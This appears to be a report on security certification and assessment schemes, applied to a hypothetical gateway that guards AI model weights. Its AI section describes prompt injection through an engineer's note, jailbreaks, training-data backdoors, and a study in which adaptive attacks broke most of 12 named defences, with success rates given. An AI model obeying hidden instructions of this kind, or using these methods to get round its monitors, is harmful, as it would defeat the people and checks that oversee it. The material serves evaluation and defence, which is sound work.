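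Nobody has shown that American products became more or less secure after the change. The 2023 study didn't compare the two systems, and the change may distort its results. Routers and firewalls evaluated under the American profiles have low AVA_VAN numbers, but they are also connected to the internet, where researchers attack them constantly. The flaws found in them would then make low levels seem less secure for reasons unrelated to the evaluation.

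### Relying on a certificate

Suppose an AI developer bought login keys in 2023 so that its engineers could approve transfers of model weights through the gateway. The chip inside each key had a certificate at AVA_VAN.5, which meant that evaluators had tried to break that version and had found no attack within reach of someone with High attack potential. The certificate was a good reason to prefer this chip to one that no independent laboratory had tried to break.

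The developer could not infer from the certificate that the keys were impossible to copy, and in 2024 it would have learned from EUCLEAK that they could be copied. The certificate was also no evidence about the rest of the key's software, or about whether an engineer might leave her key in a hotel room. EUCLEAK would not have affected the gateway's own certificate, because the keys are part of the gateway's environment.

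The developer could reasonably have treated the certificate as one piece of evidence and prepared for the chip to fail. This would have meant recording the chip and firmware version in every key, being able to cancel a key within minutes, and watching for approvals at odd hours. With the chip and firmware records, it could have identified the affected keys in an afternoon. Estonia's government did not learn that its identity cards had the same problem until more than two months after the Austrian report.

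## Can a trained AI model be evaluated in this way?

The Common Criteria works best on things that people designed, because a designer can state what each part is for and what the whole should do. Nobody designs the weights of a trained model in this sense. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on the training examples, and the developer then tests the model to find out what else it does.

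Suppose the vendor adds a language model to version 4.0 of its gateway. The model reads every transfer request, including the engineer's explanatory note, and holds anything suspicious for the security team. The vendor wants to claim that an engineer can't mislead the model into letting a transfer through. A dishonest engineer might try to do so by hiding instructions to the model in his note, an attack called prompt injection. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the person using the model tries to make it do something its developer has forbidden.

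### What the evaluator would need

The vendor can easily write the first half of the security target, which names the engineer, the misleading note and the weights, but the functional requirement is harder to write. Requirement 1 compares two accounts, and an evaluator can see at once whether they differ. "Hold every suspicious transfer" can't be checked this way, because two honest engineers may disagree about what is suspicious. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's account of how evaluations go wrong, explains that requirements in protection profiles work because they are lists, such as the encryption methods a device supports, which the evaluator tests one entry at a time. A model's behaviour isn't a list, and Patel considers it an open question what a requirement for a model should assert.

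From EAL4, the vendor must also divide the product into modules and describe what each one does. The vendor can describe the model's layers and hand over the code that runs them, but no layer has a stated purpose such as "spot hidden instructions". The weights are the closest thing to source code for the model's judgement, and an evaluator who read every number would still not know how the model treats a misleading note. Interpretability researchers can sometimes work out what part of a model responds to, but they can't yet fully describe what each part does.

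Manuals are easier to adapt to AI models. The vendor can tell the buyer which model file to install, which settings to use and which other systems the model must not reach. But a buyer who rents a model over the internet has nothing to install. The vendor runs the only deployment and changes it continually, so the buyer has no evaluated configuration to reproduce.

Life-cycle checks can verify a model's file but not what the model has learned. An evaluator can check who may replace the weights and use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, to confirm that the appliance contains the model she tested. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching signed records of the training data, code and settings to that fingerprint, so that a company can block or quarantine models that lack these records. The short position paper has no results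 yet, and it acknowledges that an intact file can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. An outsider might plant one by publishing text that later ends up in the training data, and a visit to the vendor's offices would not reveal it.

Test coverage has a clear meaning for the approval rule. The code treats all pairs of different accounts alike, so a few tests can cover millions of cases. The evaluator has no such shortcut with a language model. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible notes of just 20 tokens. Small changes in wording can also cause large, unpredictable changes in behaviour (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025), so a good result on one note is weak evidence about a similar one.

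According to Patel, an evaluator must establish that a product refused something for the right reason. If a model holds a transfer because the note contains a spelling mistake, it has passed the test by luck and may let the next note through.

Vulnerability analysis depends less on a design, because the evaluator can attack a model without understanding how it works. It has also produced the clearest evidence of how well models resist manipulation.

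### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Defences of this kind usually face a fixed collection of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with modest computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and kept adjusting them after failures. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time:

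| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
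| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had appeared very effective against a benchmark's ready-made attacks, with attack success rates as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% on the same benchmark.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a subset of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. An evaluator who used only the automated search would have missed attacks that people could find.

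The rates can't rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also don't translate into AVA_VAN levels. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence would fail, so they gave themselves ample computing power and did not measure how hard it was to break. Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) a week (1) and a rented cluster of processors that the evaluator counts as specialised equipment (4). The defence is public and anyone can query the model, so knowledge and access add no points and the total is 11. The product passes at AVA_VAN.2 but fails at AVA_VAN.3. If a proficient person can do the same in an afternoon on a laptop, the total is 3 and the product fails at every level.

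These results date from October 2025, and newer defences may do better. A buyer should still want to see them tested against similar attacks before believing the developers' figures. The filters had some value even in this study, since they can block unsophisticated attackers cheaply.

### Can statistics replace a specification?

One view is that evaluators can adapt the method by measuring properties they cannot specify. ETSI, a European standards body, argues in a white paper on its AI work that agreed metrics, test procedures and an evaluation of the final model can be used to "certify" a certain level. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* describes a guide with metrics for correctness, robustness and security. The guide also covers risk-based testing, in which testers concentrate on the failures that would do the most harm.

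This can work well for ordinary use. Suppose the evaluator draws 3,000 notes at random from those that honest engineers write, and the model handles every one correctly. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate on such notes is below 0.1%, even though nobody can explain how the model reaches its decisions.

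The engineer who wants to steal the weights looks for a note that works rather than picking one at random, and he may be able to try many times. MetaSecAlign's 2% and 96% differ because the attackers behaved differently, so a larger sample of the old attacks would only have made the 2% more precise.

Fixed test suites also lose value as developers learn from them. Nasr and colleagues note that many developers use specific attack examples to build a defence, for instance by training the model on them. A good score on similar examples may then reflect familiarity with the test. The prescribed tests in American protection profiles have the same weakness, but an AI developer can train a model directly on a published suite without understanding why any of the attacks work.

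A fixed suite is still useful for comparing two versions of a model or exposing a defence that fails against well-known attacks, but passing it is only weak evidence of security. Testers also often use another model to judge the results, and that model can make mistakes or be fooled itself. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

On the opposing view, a Common Criteria evaluation requires a designed artefact, and statistics can't substitute for a design. Much of what the higher EALs add is design evidence. Without such evidence for the model, an evaluator who moves from EAL1 to EAL7 learns more about the software around it but little more about how it decides. Access to the weights lets her run additional automated attacks, but Nasr and colleagues found that those using this access were unreliable against language models.

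This objection is persuasive against a claim such as "no engineer can mislead the model". A narrower claim may still hold, for example that ten experts with full knowledge of the defence attacked this version of the model for 60 days and found nothing. That would be a meaningful grade of how hard people had tried, similar to an AVA_VAN number, but it would apply only to the version they attacked.

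### One version, changed weekly

For gateway 4.0, the version has to include the weights, any filter in front of the model, the tools the model can use and the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model). If the vendor rewrites one sentence of that prompt, the evaluator's attacks may have different results. If the evaluation takes six months and the vendor changes the prompt every week, the prompt will have changed about 26 times by the time the certificate arrives.

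Patel describes two ways to certify software that keeps changing. A scheme could certify the process that produces new versions and examine a sample of them, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Neither is ready for use, and under either one a certificate would mean less than it does now. Certifying the process seems especially weak for models, because a developer can follow a careful training procedure and still produce a model that is easy to mislead.

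ETSI (2026) has published a method for automated, continuous assessment, arguing that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. Rerunning the same tests after every change can reveal that an update has broken something, but passing them doesn't show that the new version resists an attacker who adapts.

### Parts that laboratories can already evaluate

Evaluators can apply their usual methods to much of the conventional hardware and software that a model runs on. One example is a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that isolates its contents from the rest of the machine.

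| Part | Example of a claim | What the evaluator can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware enclave | Someone who controls the server's operating system can't read the weights while the model runs | Chip design, code, and physical and software attacks |
| Key store | The key that decrypts the weights never leaves the device | Design, key-handling code and attacks on the device |
| Access gateway | No file leaves without approval from a second account | Rules, code and tests of each case |
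| Serving software, which runs the model for customers | One customer can't read another's prompts | Design, source code and attempts to cross the boundary |
| The model | Instructions hidden in a document don't change what the model does | Its behaviour under the attacks that people have tried |

A certificate for one of the first four parts doesn't guarantee that the part is secure, as ROCA and EUCLEAK showed, but the evaluator can at least compare the product with its design. Rented hardware can be an exception. Encryption keys depend on random numbers, and an evaluator needs to know which physical process produces those numbers. Patel notes that a customer who rents a virtual machine (a simulated computer on shared hardware) may be unable to find out.

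The vendor can use this division when it designs version 4.0. If Requirement 1 stays in ordinary code, the model can hold a transfer but can't release one. Even if an engineer fools the model completely, the gateway protects the weights as well as version 3.2 did. The evaluator can certify the approval rule without judging the model, as long as she confirms that nothing the model produces can bypass the rule. But the certificate would give no assurance that the model catches anything.

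### Standards written for AI

On 3 February 2026, ISO began a project to adapt the Common Criteria to AI. The planned standard, currently titled ISO/IEC 26160, is meant to explain how evaluators should apply the existing assurance requirements and work units to AI functions. ISO is also considering a new class of functional requirements for AI, which would address what a vendor should claim. The project is at an early stage, with a draft from a working group.

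*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), presented at the annual Common Criteria conference (ICCC), takes a more conventional route. It describes a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems of all kinds. The speakers apply vulnerability analysis and ordinary penetration testing to AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard, prEN 18282, whereas other evaluations concentrate on exploiting the model. If those assets include weights and training data, a laboratory can use familiar methods to test whether an intruder can copy or alter them. But a product could pass and still obey an instruction hidden in a note unless the profile also covers the model's behaviour.

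ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. Developers must protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk, publish hashes of the model components they share, and record where public training data came from. According to the standard, developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

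The ETSI standard's testing rules are less demanding. As part of a security assessment, developers must test every model they release, but ETSI only recommends using independent testers and retesting after a major update. A developer could therefore meet the requirement by testing its own model once. The standard also requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but doesn't specify how strong the attacker is, and it has no assurance levels. A companion document covers how to assess whether a system conforms.

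### Certificates under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to ISMS.online's *The EU AI Act August 2026 deadline has been delayed*. Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. A general-purpose model does not count as high-risk simply because it is powerful.

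Under paragraph 2 of the European Union's *Article 42*, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate from a European cybersecurity scheme whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers, and not to accuracy or robustness.

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system keeps its encryption keys in a certified device. The law refers to AI systems that have a certificate, so a certificate for the device alone may not create any presumption. If the bank had the whole system certified, but the security target covered only keys and user accounts, the bank would still need other evidence that loan applicants can't manipulate the model through what they submit in an application.

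The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, added a second route. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, now counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in that act. The EU also made its AI Office responsible for assessing high-risk systems before they go on sale if they need a third-party assessment and their provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Some product categories are exempt, and the European Commission must delegate the work to approved assessment bodies.

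It is still unclear how well these assessments will suit AI. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the act relies on procedures from other product laws and therefore classifies systems without adequately considering risks specific to AI. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers companies non-binding advice in its *Conformity assessment guideline* while they wait for harmonised European standards.

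The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The European Union lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 42, but the presumption in that article has little practical use until the requirements in Article 15 apply.

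## What can documents, interviews and tests each show about a company?

A Common Criteria laboratory can evaluate the transfer gateway without visiting the AI developer that installs it. The laboratory accepts the security target's assumptions about the developer's network and staff. Anyone who assesses the developer as a company has to check those assumptions, as well as protections unrelated to the gateway, such as how the developer vets new staff.

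In SP 800-53A, which covers the US government's own systems, NIST gives assessors three methods: examine, interview and test. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts them for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Assessors of an AI developer have the same task of finding out whether a private company does what its security plan describes, although model weights are a different sort of asset.

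### Examine, interview and test

Ross and Pillitteri sort what an assessor can look at into four kinds. Specifications are documents such as policies, plans and designs. Mechanisms are safeguards built into hardware or software. Activities are things people do, such as making backups or watching network traffic, and individuals are the people who do them.

Examining something means reviewing, studying, inspecting or analysing it. Interviewing means discussing it with a person or a group. Testing means exercising a mechanism or an activity under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

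"Examine" therefore covers opening the settings on a server or watching an engineer request a transfer of weights, as well as reading documents. In a test, the assessor sets the conditions herself, for example by requesting a transfer and then trying to approve it from the same account. If she reports only that she "examined" the approval step, a reader can't tell whether she opened the server's settings or read a description of them.

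Each procedure in the guidance begins with short statements that the assessor must find true or not. For accounts with special powers, such as administrators' accounts, there are three:

- the company has defined who may have such an account;
- only those people have one;
- they use an ordinary account for ordinary work.

Documents can settle the first. For the second, the assessor can compare the company's list of administrators with a list of accounts generated by the system itself. For the third, she needs to check activity logs or watch administrators at work, because people often stay logged in to the powerful account for convenience.

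The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". She can also give the second verdict when she can't get enough information, so a developer gains nothing by withholding a record.

The guidance is much less strict about methods. It lists documents to read, people to interview and mechanisms to test, but the assessor chooses from the list, and Ross and Pillitteri don't specify how many methods or items to choose. One assessor might test the approval step on every server while another reads the policy and talks to two engineers, and both could report that they followed the federal procedure.

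### Basic, focused and comprehensive

An organisation states which of those two assessments it wants by setting depth and coverage, each of which has three values. The entries below on documents, mechanisms and coverage come from NIST's assessment cases, and those on interviews and tests come from SP 800-53A.

| | Basic | Focused | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Look for the required content and obvious errors | Read in more depth | Establish that the document is correct, complete and consistent |
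| Watching mechanisms and activities | See whether they appear to work as intended | Investigate actively as well | Analyse in detail, and follow up with further inspections |
| Interviews | Broad, general questions | Detailed questions on particular areas | Probing questions where earlier answers call for them |
| Tests | No knowledge of the internals | Some knowledge of the internals | Substantial knowledge of the internals |
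| Coverage | A representative sample | The same, plus particular items that matter | A larger sample still |

Depth can't make up for poor coverage. Suppose 40 machines hold copies of the weights, and someone has switched off the approval step on three of them. An assessor who picks eight machines at random has about a 50% chance of missing all three, however carefully she inspects the eight. Focused coverage would help if it led her to also check the machine that stores last year's model, since people tend to neglect old machines.

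None of the three values corresponds to an AVA_VAN number. A comprehensive test can try the approval step with every combination of accounts and files without simulating a theft. A developer that wants to know whether a criminal gang could break in has to request that test separately.

### Evidence for one control

The two-engineer approval rule supports the claim about the criminal group only if the developer has designed the rule and put it in place, and the rule works every day and can stop the group. The table lists what five kinds of evidence can show about each of these conditions, along with a false claim that each kind could fail to expose.

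| Evidence | Designed? | Exists? | Works every day? | Defeats the group? | A false claim that could survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Shows the rule and its exceptions | Shows only that someone intended it | Shows nothing | Shows which attacks the writers considered | "We have installed the approval step" |
| Configuration record | Shows how engineers turned the rule into settings | Good evidence for that server on that date | Needs a series of records | Can reveal known weaknesses, such as outdated software | "Every server has these settings" |
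| Log | Shows little | Shows that engineers use the approval step | Good evidence for the transfers it records | Shows attempts that somebody detected | "Nothing left without approval" |
| Interview | Brings out the reasons for the rule | Shows what staff believe | Brings out shortcuts that staff admit to | Shows how staff would react to a bribe or threat | "We always wait for the second engineer" |
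| Test | Shows whether the rule handles the cases tried | Strong evidence for the systems tested | Covers the days of the test | The best evidence, up to the testers' skill | "There is no other way out" |

The log records only transfers that went through the approval system, and a thief would prefer to bypass that system. An assessor who finds an approval beside all 2,000 entries has learned only that the recorded transfers were approved. To look for unrecorded ones, she needs a source that the approval system doesn't produce, such as the cloud provider's bill for data leaving the cluster.

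Evidence supports a claim only weakly if it would probably have turned up even if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a server's approval step for copying files works. She guesses that 95% of companies with a working approval step have a sensible policy, but so do 80% of companies without a working one. Reading the policy raises her confidence to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. A colleague who also starts at 50% tries to copy a harmless file without approval. He expects the server to block him 98% of the time if the approval step works, and 10% of the time, for some unrelated reason, if it doesn't. When it blocks him, his confidence rises to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.10), or about 91%.

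These figures are invented, but they also show that a missing document can change an assessor's confidence more than a good one. If the developer has no policy, her confidence falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, whereas a good policy barely changed it.

### What reading and asking can uncover

An assessor will therefore learn more from documents if she looks for problems in them, and she can find some without testing any systems. The policy may allow 12 people to approve transfers while the system's list of approvers has 31. The network diagram may show a backup server that no policy mentions. The developer's risk assessment may rate theft by staff as unlikely because "we hire carefully", which is a weak argument when the attacker is a group that bribes people after they join.

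Interviews are good at finding unclear responsibility. If an interviewer separately asks two team leaders who removes an engineer's access when she changes jobs, each may name the other. A test would find an account left active this way only if the testers happened to try it, and even then it wouldn't show why the account was still there.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment built around interviews with everyone involved in an AI system, from the leaders who commission it to the people it affects. Assessors first chart who is responsible for what at each stage, then ask each person whether they did their part. They also examine data, models and experimental results, because interviews mostly reveal the process, not its results. The researchers tried the method on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's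 tool for allocating housing, and report early evidence that it finds problems specific to each system. Two trials run by the method's designers can't show how many problems it misses. The trials also assessed how well organisations build and run AI systems, not how well they protect them from theft.

Some aspects of security can't be tested. Testers can't threaten an engineer's family to see whether she hands over her login key, but an interviewer can ask whether she knows whom to call if someone does. Testers also can't measure whether the developer would take its most profitable model offline in the middle of the night because it suspected a theft. Minutes of the last emergency and an interview with the person who was on duty would at least show whether anyone has the authority to do so.

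### What the company can arrange

The developer normally chooses which diagrams to send, which engineers to make available for interviews and which month's logs to export. This can skew the result even when the developer is honest, because a busy security manager will naturally offer the cluster with the best records and the engineer who explains things well.

An assessor can take back some of this control by choosing the dates and servers herself, asking for records that nobody prepared for her, and watching the screen while an engineer opens the settings. These steps still count as "examine", but the evidence they produce is much harder to stage. They also depend on her knowing what exists, because she can't ask for a server nobody has mentioned.

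Interviews show what staff believe. An engineer who has only used the newer servers may sincerely say that every transfer needs approval, even if the older servers don't require it. Interviewing her colleagues may not help, since they may all have learned the rule from the same training slides, in which case their agreement adds little evidence beyond the slides themselves.

Even perfect records and truthful staff can't settle the fourth part of the claim. They can show that engineers follow the approval rule, but the criminal group won't follow it. Documents can help the assessor list the routes an attacker might take, but they can't confirm that the routes she thinks are closed are actually closed.

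The developer also partly controls what tests can show, because it decides which systems the testers may access and for how long. It may, for example, exclude an old storage cluster because an outage there would be expensive.

### How deep do the main schemes go?

Companies that want an outside assessment of their security can choose from several schemes. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI. The US Defense Department applies the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to its contractors, and FedRAMP covers cloud services that federal agencies use. Banks in the European Union undergo simulated attacks under TIBER-EU. AIUC-1 is a new certificate for AI agents, which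 are AI systems that carry out tasks somewhat independently.

| Scheme | What the check covers | Who checks | Does the check include an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of the company's controls on one date | Accounting firm | No |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of controls over a period | Accounting firm | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | How the company manages security or AI | Certification body | Not required |
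| CMMC Level 1 | 15 basic requirements | The contractor itself | No |
| CMMC Level 2 | 110 requirements | The contractor or an accredited assessor | Not required |
| CMMC Level 3 | 24 further requirements | Government assessors | The contractor must arrange yearly penetration tests |
| FedRAMP, Moderate and High | 323 and 410 controls | Usually an accredited assessor | Yes |
| TIBER-EU | Whether a simulated attacker can reach critical functions | Hired attackers, with an authority overseeing | Yes, on live systems |
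| AIUC-1 | One AI agent or agent system | AIUC and an accredited auditor | Yes, on the agent |

The FedRAMP figures are for its established route, which uses NIST's catalogue of controls. Since 2025 FedRAMP has also been developing a route called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on long written plans.

#### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report starts from the company's own description of its systems and controls. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists the five subjects a report can address: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on the description and on whether the controls are suitably designed. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and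 lists the tests and their results. Under the AICPA's guidance, interviews alone are not enough to conclude that the controls operated effectively.

This makes Type II much better evidence for the third part of the running claim, although how much better depends on the kind of failure, because sampling usually finds careless habits but rarely finds isolated thefts. Suppose engineers make 2,000 transfers in a year, and the accountant checks 25 at random. If the approval step was off for five weeks and nothing was approved in that time, she has about a 92% chance of picking at least one unapproved transfer. But if the step worked all year and a thief got five transfers past it, she has only about a 6% chance of picking at least one of them. A program that compared all 2,000 transfers with their approvals would find both kinds of failure, provided that the thief's transfers were in the records.

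The AICPA has proposed updating the criteria behind these reports to make the reports more relevant, usable and valuable, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that comments are open until mid-January. KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI. New criteria could widen what accountants examine, but wouldn't by themselves make the examinations more thorough.

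#### ISO certificates

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a company's management system, meaning how it identifies risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes. Auditors first review the documents to see whether the company is ready. On a second visit, they interview staff, watch work and sample records to find out whether the system is in use. They return for shorter checks in each of the next two years, and the certificate is valid for three years.

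ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. The accounting firm Aprio (2026), which is accredited to issue these certificates, says the standard sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system. Aprio's accreditation is based on ISO/IEC 17021, which covers the competence and impartiality of certifiers.

Under either standard, the developer decides which sites and activities the certificate covers. It might certify its customer service platform and leave out the research cluster where the weights are stored. It could also include the cluster, recognise that a well-funded gang might get in, and accept that risk for another year. It would still keep its certificate, because it would have managed the risk as the standard requires.

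#### CMMC and FedRAMP

CMMC's levels combine the strength of the required protections with the thoroughness of the assessment, much as the Orange Book's grades did. A contractor at a higher level has to meet more requirements and also gets a stricter assessor. The exception is Level 2, where every contractor has to meet the same 110 requirements, but some contracts allow a self-assessment, while others require an assessment by an accredited outsider, in either case every three years. Two companies at "Level 2" can therefore promise the same protection with very different assurance that they provide it.

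The 110 requirements break down into 320 statements, which assessors check using an earlier edition of the methods described by Ross and Pillitteri. At every level, a senior official must also affirm once a year that the company still complies. This affirmation is a representation and adds no evidence about the servers. However, a false statement to the government can lead to a lawsuit, so the official has a strong reason to ask someone before signing.

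FedRAMP requires more testing. The assessor reads the provider's security plan, interviews staff and checks settings, and also scans the service for known weaknesses and carries out a penetration test. FedRAMP's guidance for penetration tests sets attack routes to try, including phishing the provider's employees and breaking from one customer's space into another's. The assessor repeats part of this work each year. An AI developer's public interface could go through all of this while its training cluster stays outside the assessment boundary, if federal agencies never use the cluster.

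Whether a provider falls under FedRAMP's Moderate or High baseline depends on how much harm a breach would do to the government. A provider at High has to satisfy more controls but hasn't necessarily faced a more skilled penetration tester.

#### Threat-led tests of banks

The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks' defences against cyberattacks, in 2018. A test begins with research into who would attack a particular bank and how. Specialists use this research to write a few realistic scenarios, which a hired team then carries out on the bank's live systems. Only a few employees know about the test, so the people who defend the network have to notice the intruders and react as they would to real ones.

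Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms that regulators select must go through such a test at least every three years, and the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If the attackers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's password, so that they can spend the remaining weeks finding out how far a successful intruder would get. Afterwards the attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix what they found. An authority attests that the test followed the rules, but the firm does not receive a pass or fail result.

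This scheme comes closest to the fourth part of the running claim. In the research phase, the AI developer would have to say which criminal group it means, and the attack would use that group's methods against the company as it actually runs. If the team reached the weights only after a leg-up, such as being given a password, the developer has learned that its inner defences are weak, but it still has to judge how hard it is for the group to steal a password.

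A few scenarios over 12 weeks also leave much of the company unexamined. A real gang could break the law or wait a year for the right engineer to run into debt, and hired testers can do neither. Reading the settings of all 40 servers covers more than a red team does, because the team needs only one of them.

#### AIUC-1 and the AICPA

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) says that an independent auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs technical evaluations that include thousands of adversarial prompts. Before fully accrediting Sensiba, AIUC observed it auditing the customer-service company Cresta. Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC authorised as an auditor, says that the adversarial scenarios come from real incidents and that the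 testing happens every quarter.

From these descriptions, AIUC-1 seems to combine all three kinds of evidence more directly than SOC 2 does. Both descriptions come from firms that sell the audits, though, and neither gives the proportion of agents that fail. If AIUC only replays attacks from past incidents, an agent that does well may still fail against attackers who adapt, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defences.

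The security executive Lenny Zeltser raises other doubts in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the auditor will look at. In the parts on safety and society, which involve more judgement, a vendor can satisfy some requirements with documentation alone. The certificate reflects the yearly audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

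In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). theprofessions.cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the two existing schemes. It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

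Together the two schemes would cover the company's controls and the agent's behaviour, which neither does alone. The SOC 2 half matters more for the claim about stolen weights. Thousands of hostile prompts may show whether customers can make an agent misbehave, but they don't test whether the criminal group can steal the weights file from the server. The joint certificate will have little bearing on that claim unless the company's description includes the server and testers attack it.

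### When an outsider checks a company's own score

US defence contractors provide some of the best evidence of how inaccurate self-assessments can be. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information have had to meet NIST's 110 requirements, and for years the Defense Department largely relied on their own assurances that they did. In 2019 the department's Inspector General audited about ten of them and found weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), known but unfixed flaws, and staff with more access than their jobs required. The contractors had agreed to prevent all of these problems. The Inspector General did not choose the companies at random, so the audit can't show what share of all contractors had such problems.

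From late 2020, contractors had to give the US Defense Department a score for their cybersecurity. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. The contractor MORSECORP reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant put its score at −142, according to the US Justice Department. MORSECORP corrected its score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

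Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 in another settlement that year. The government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist, and that a laboratory doing the defence work had gone without antivirus software. If that is right, how the score was calculated hardly mattered, because nobody had assessed the machines that held the information. An outside assessor who asked to see the campus-wide system would have quickly discovered that it didn't exist.

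Lawsuits usually follow an insider's complaint and involve the worst cases, so most contractors' scores may be much closer to the truth. But these cases show that a plausible score can be wrong by most of the scale for more than a year without the customer noticing. In both cases, outsiders could have found the problem by reading documents, conducting interviews and inspecting the machines, without attacking any systems.

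GAO's 2018 review of the Defense Department's weapon systems is a better source on the gap between what staff believe and what an attacker can do. Between 2012 and 2017, the department's own testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the systems under development that they tested. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. One test report showed that a programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Its officials said they had identified a solution, but for some reason nobody had put it in place.

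## What do AI developers claim about their security, and what has been checked?

Some AI developers have published security claims similar to the invented one about an organised criminal group. These claims describe the attacker in different ways, so comparing them requires a common scale. The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weight security.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. A security level (SL) is the protection needed to stop the matching category:

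| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber organisation on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
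| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These sizes supply some of the detail missing from the invented claim. An assessor who knows that "an organised criminal group" means about ten professionals with $1 million can judge whether a hired team of three working for two weeks is a fair test.

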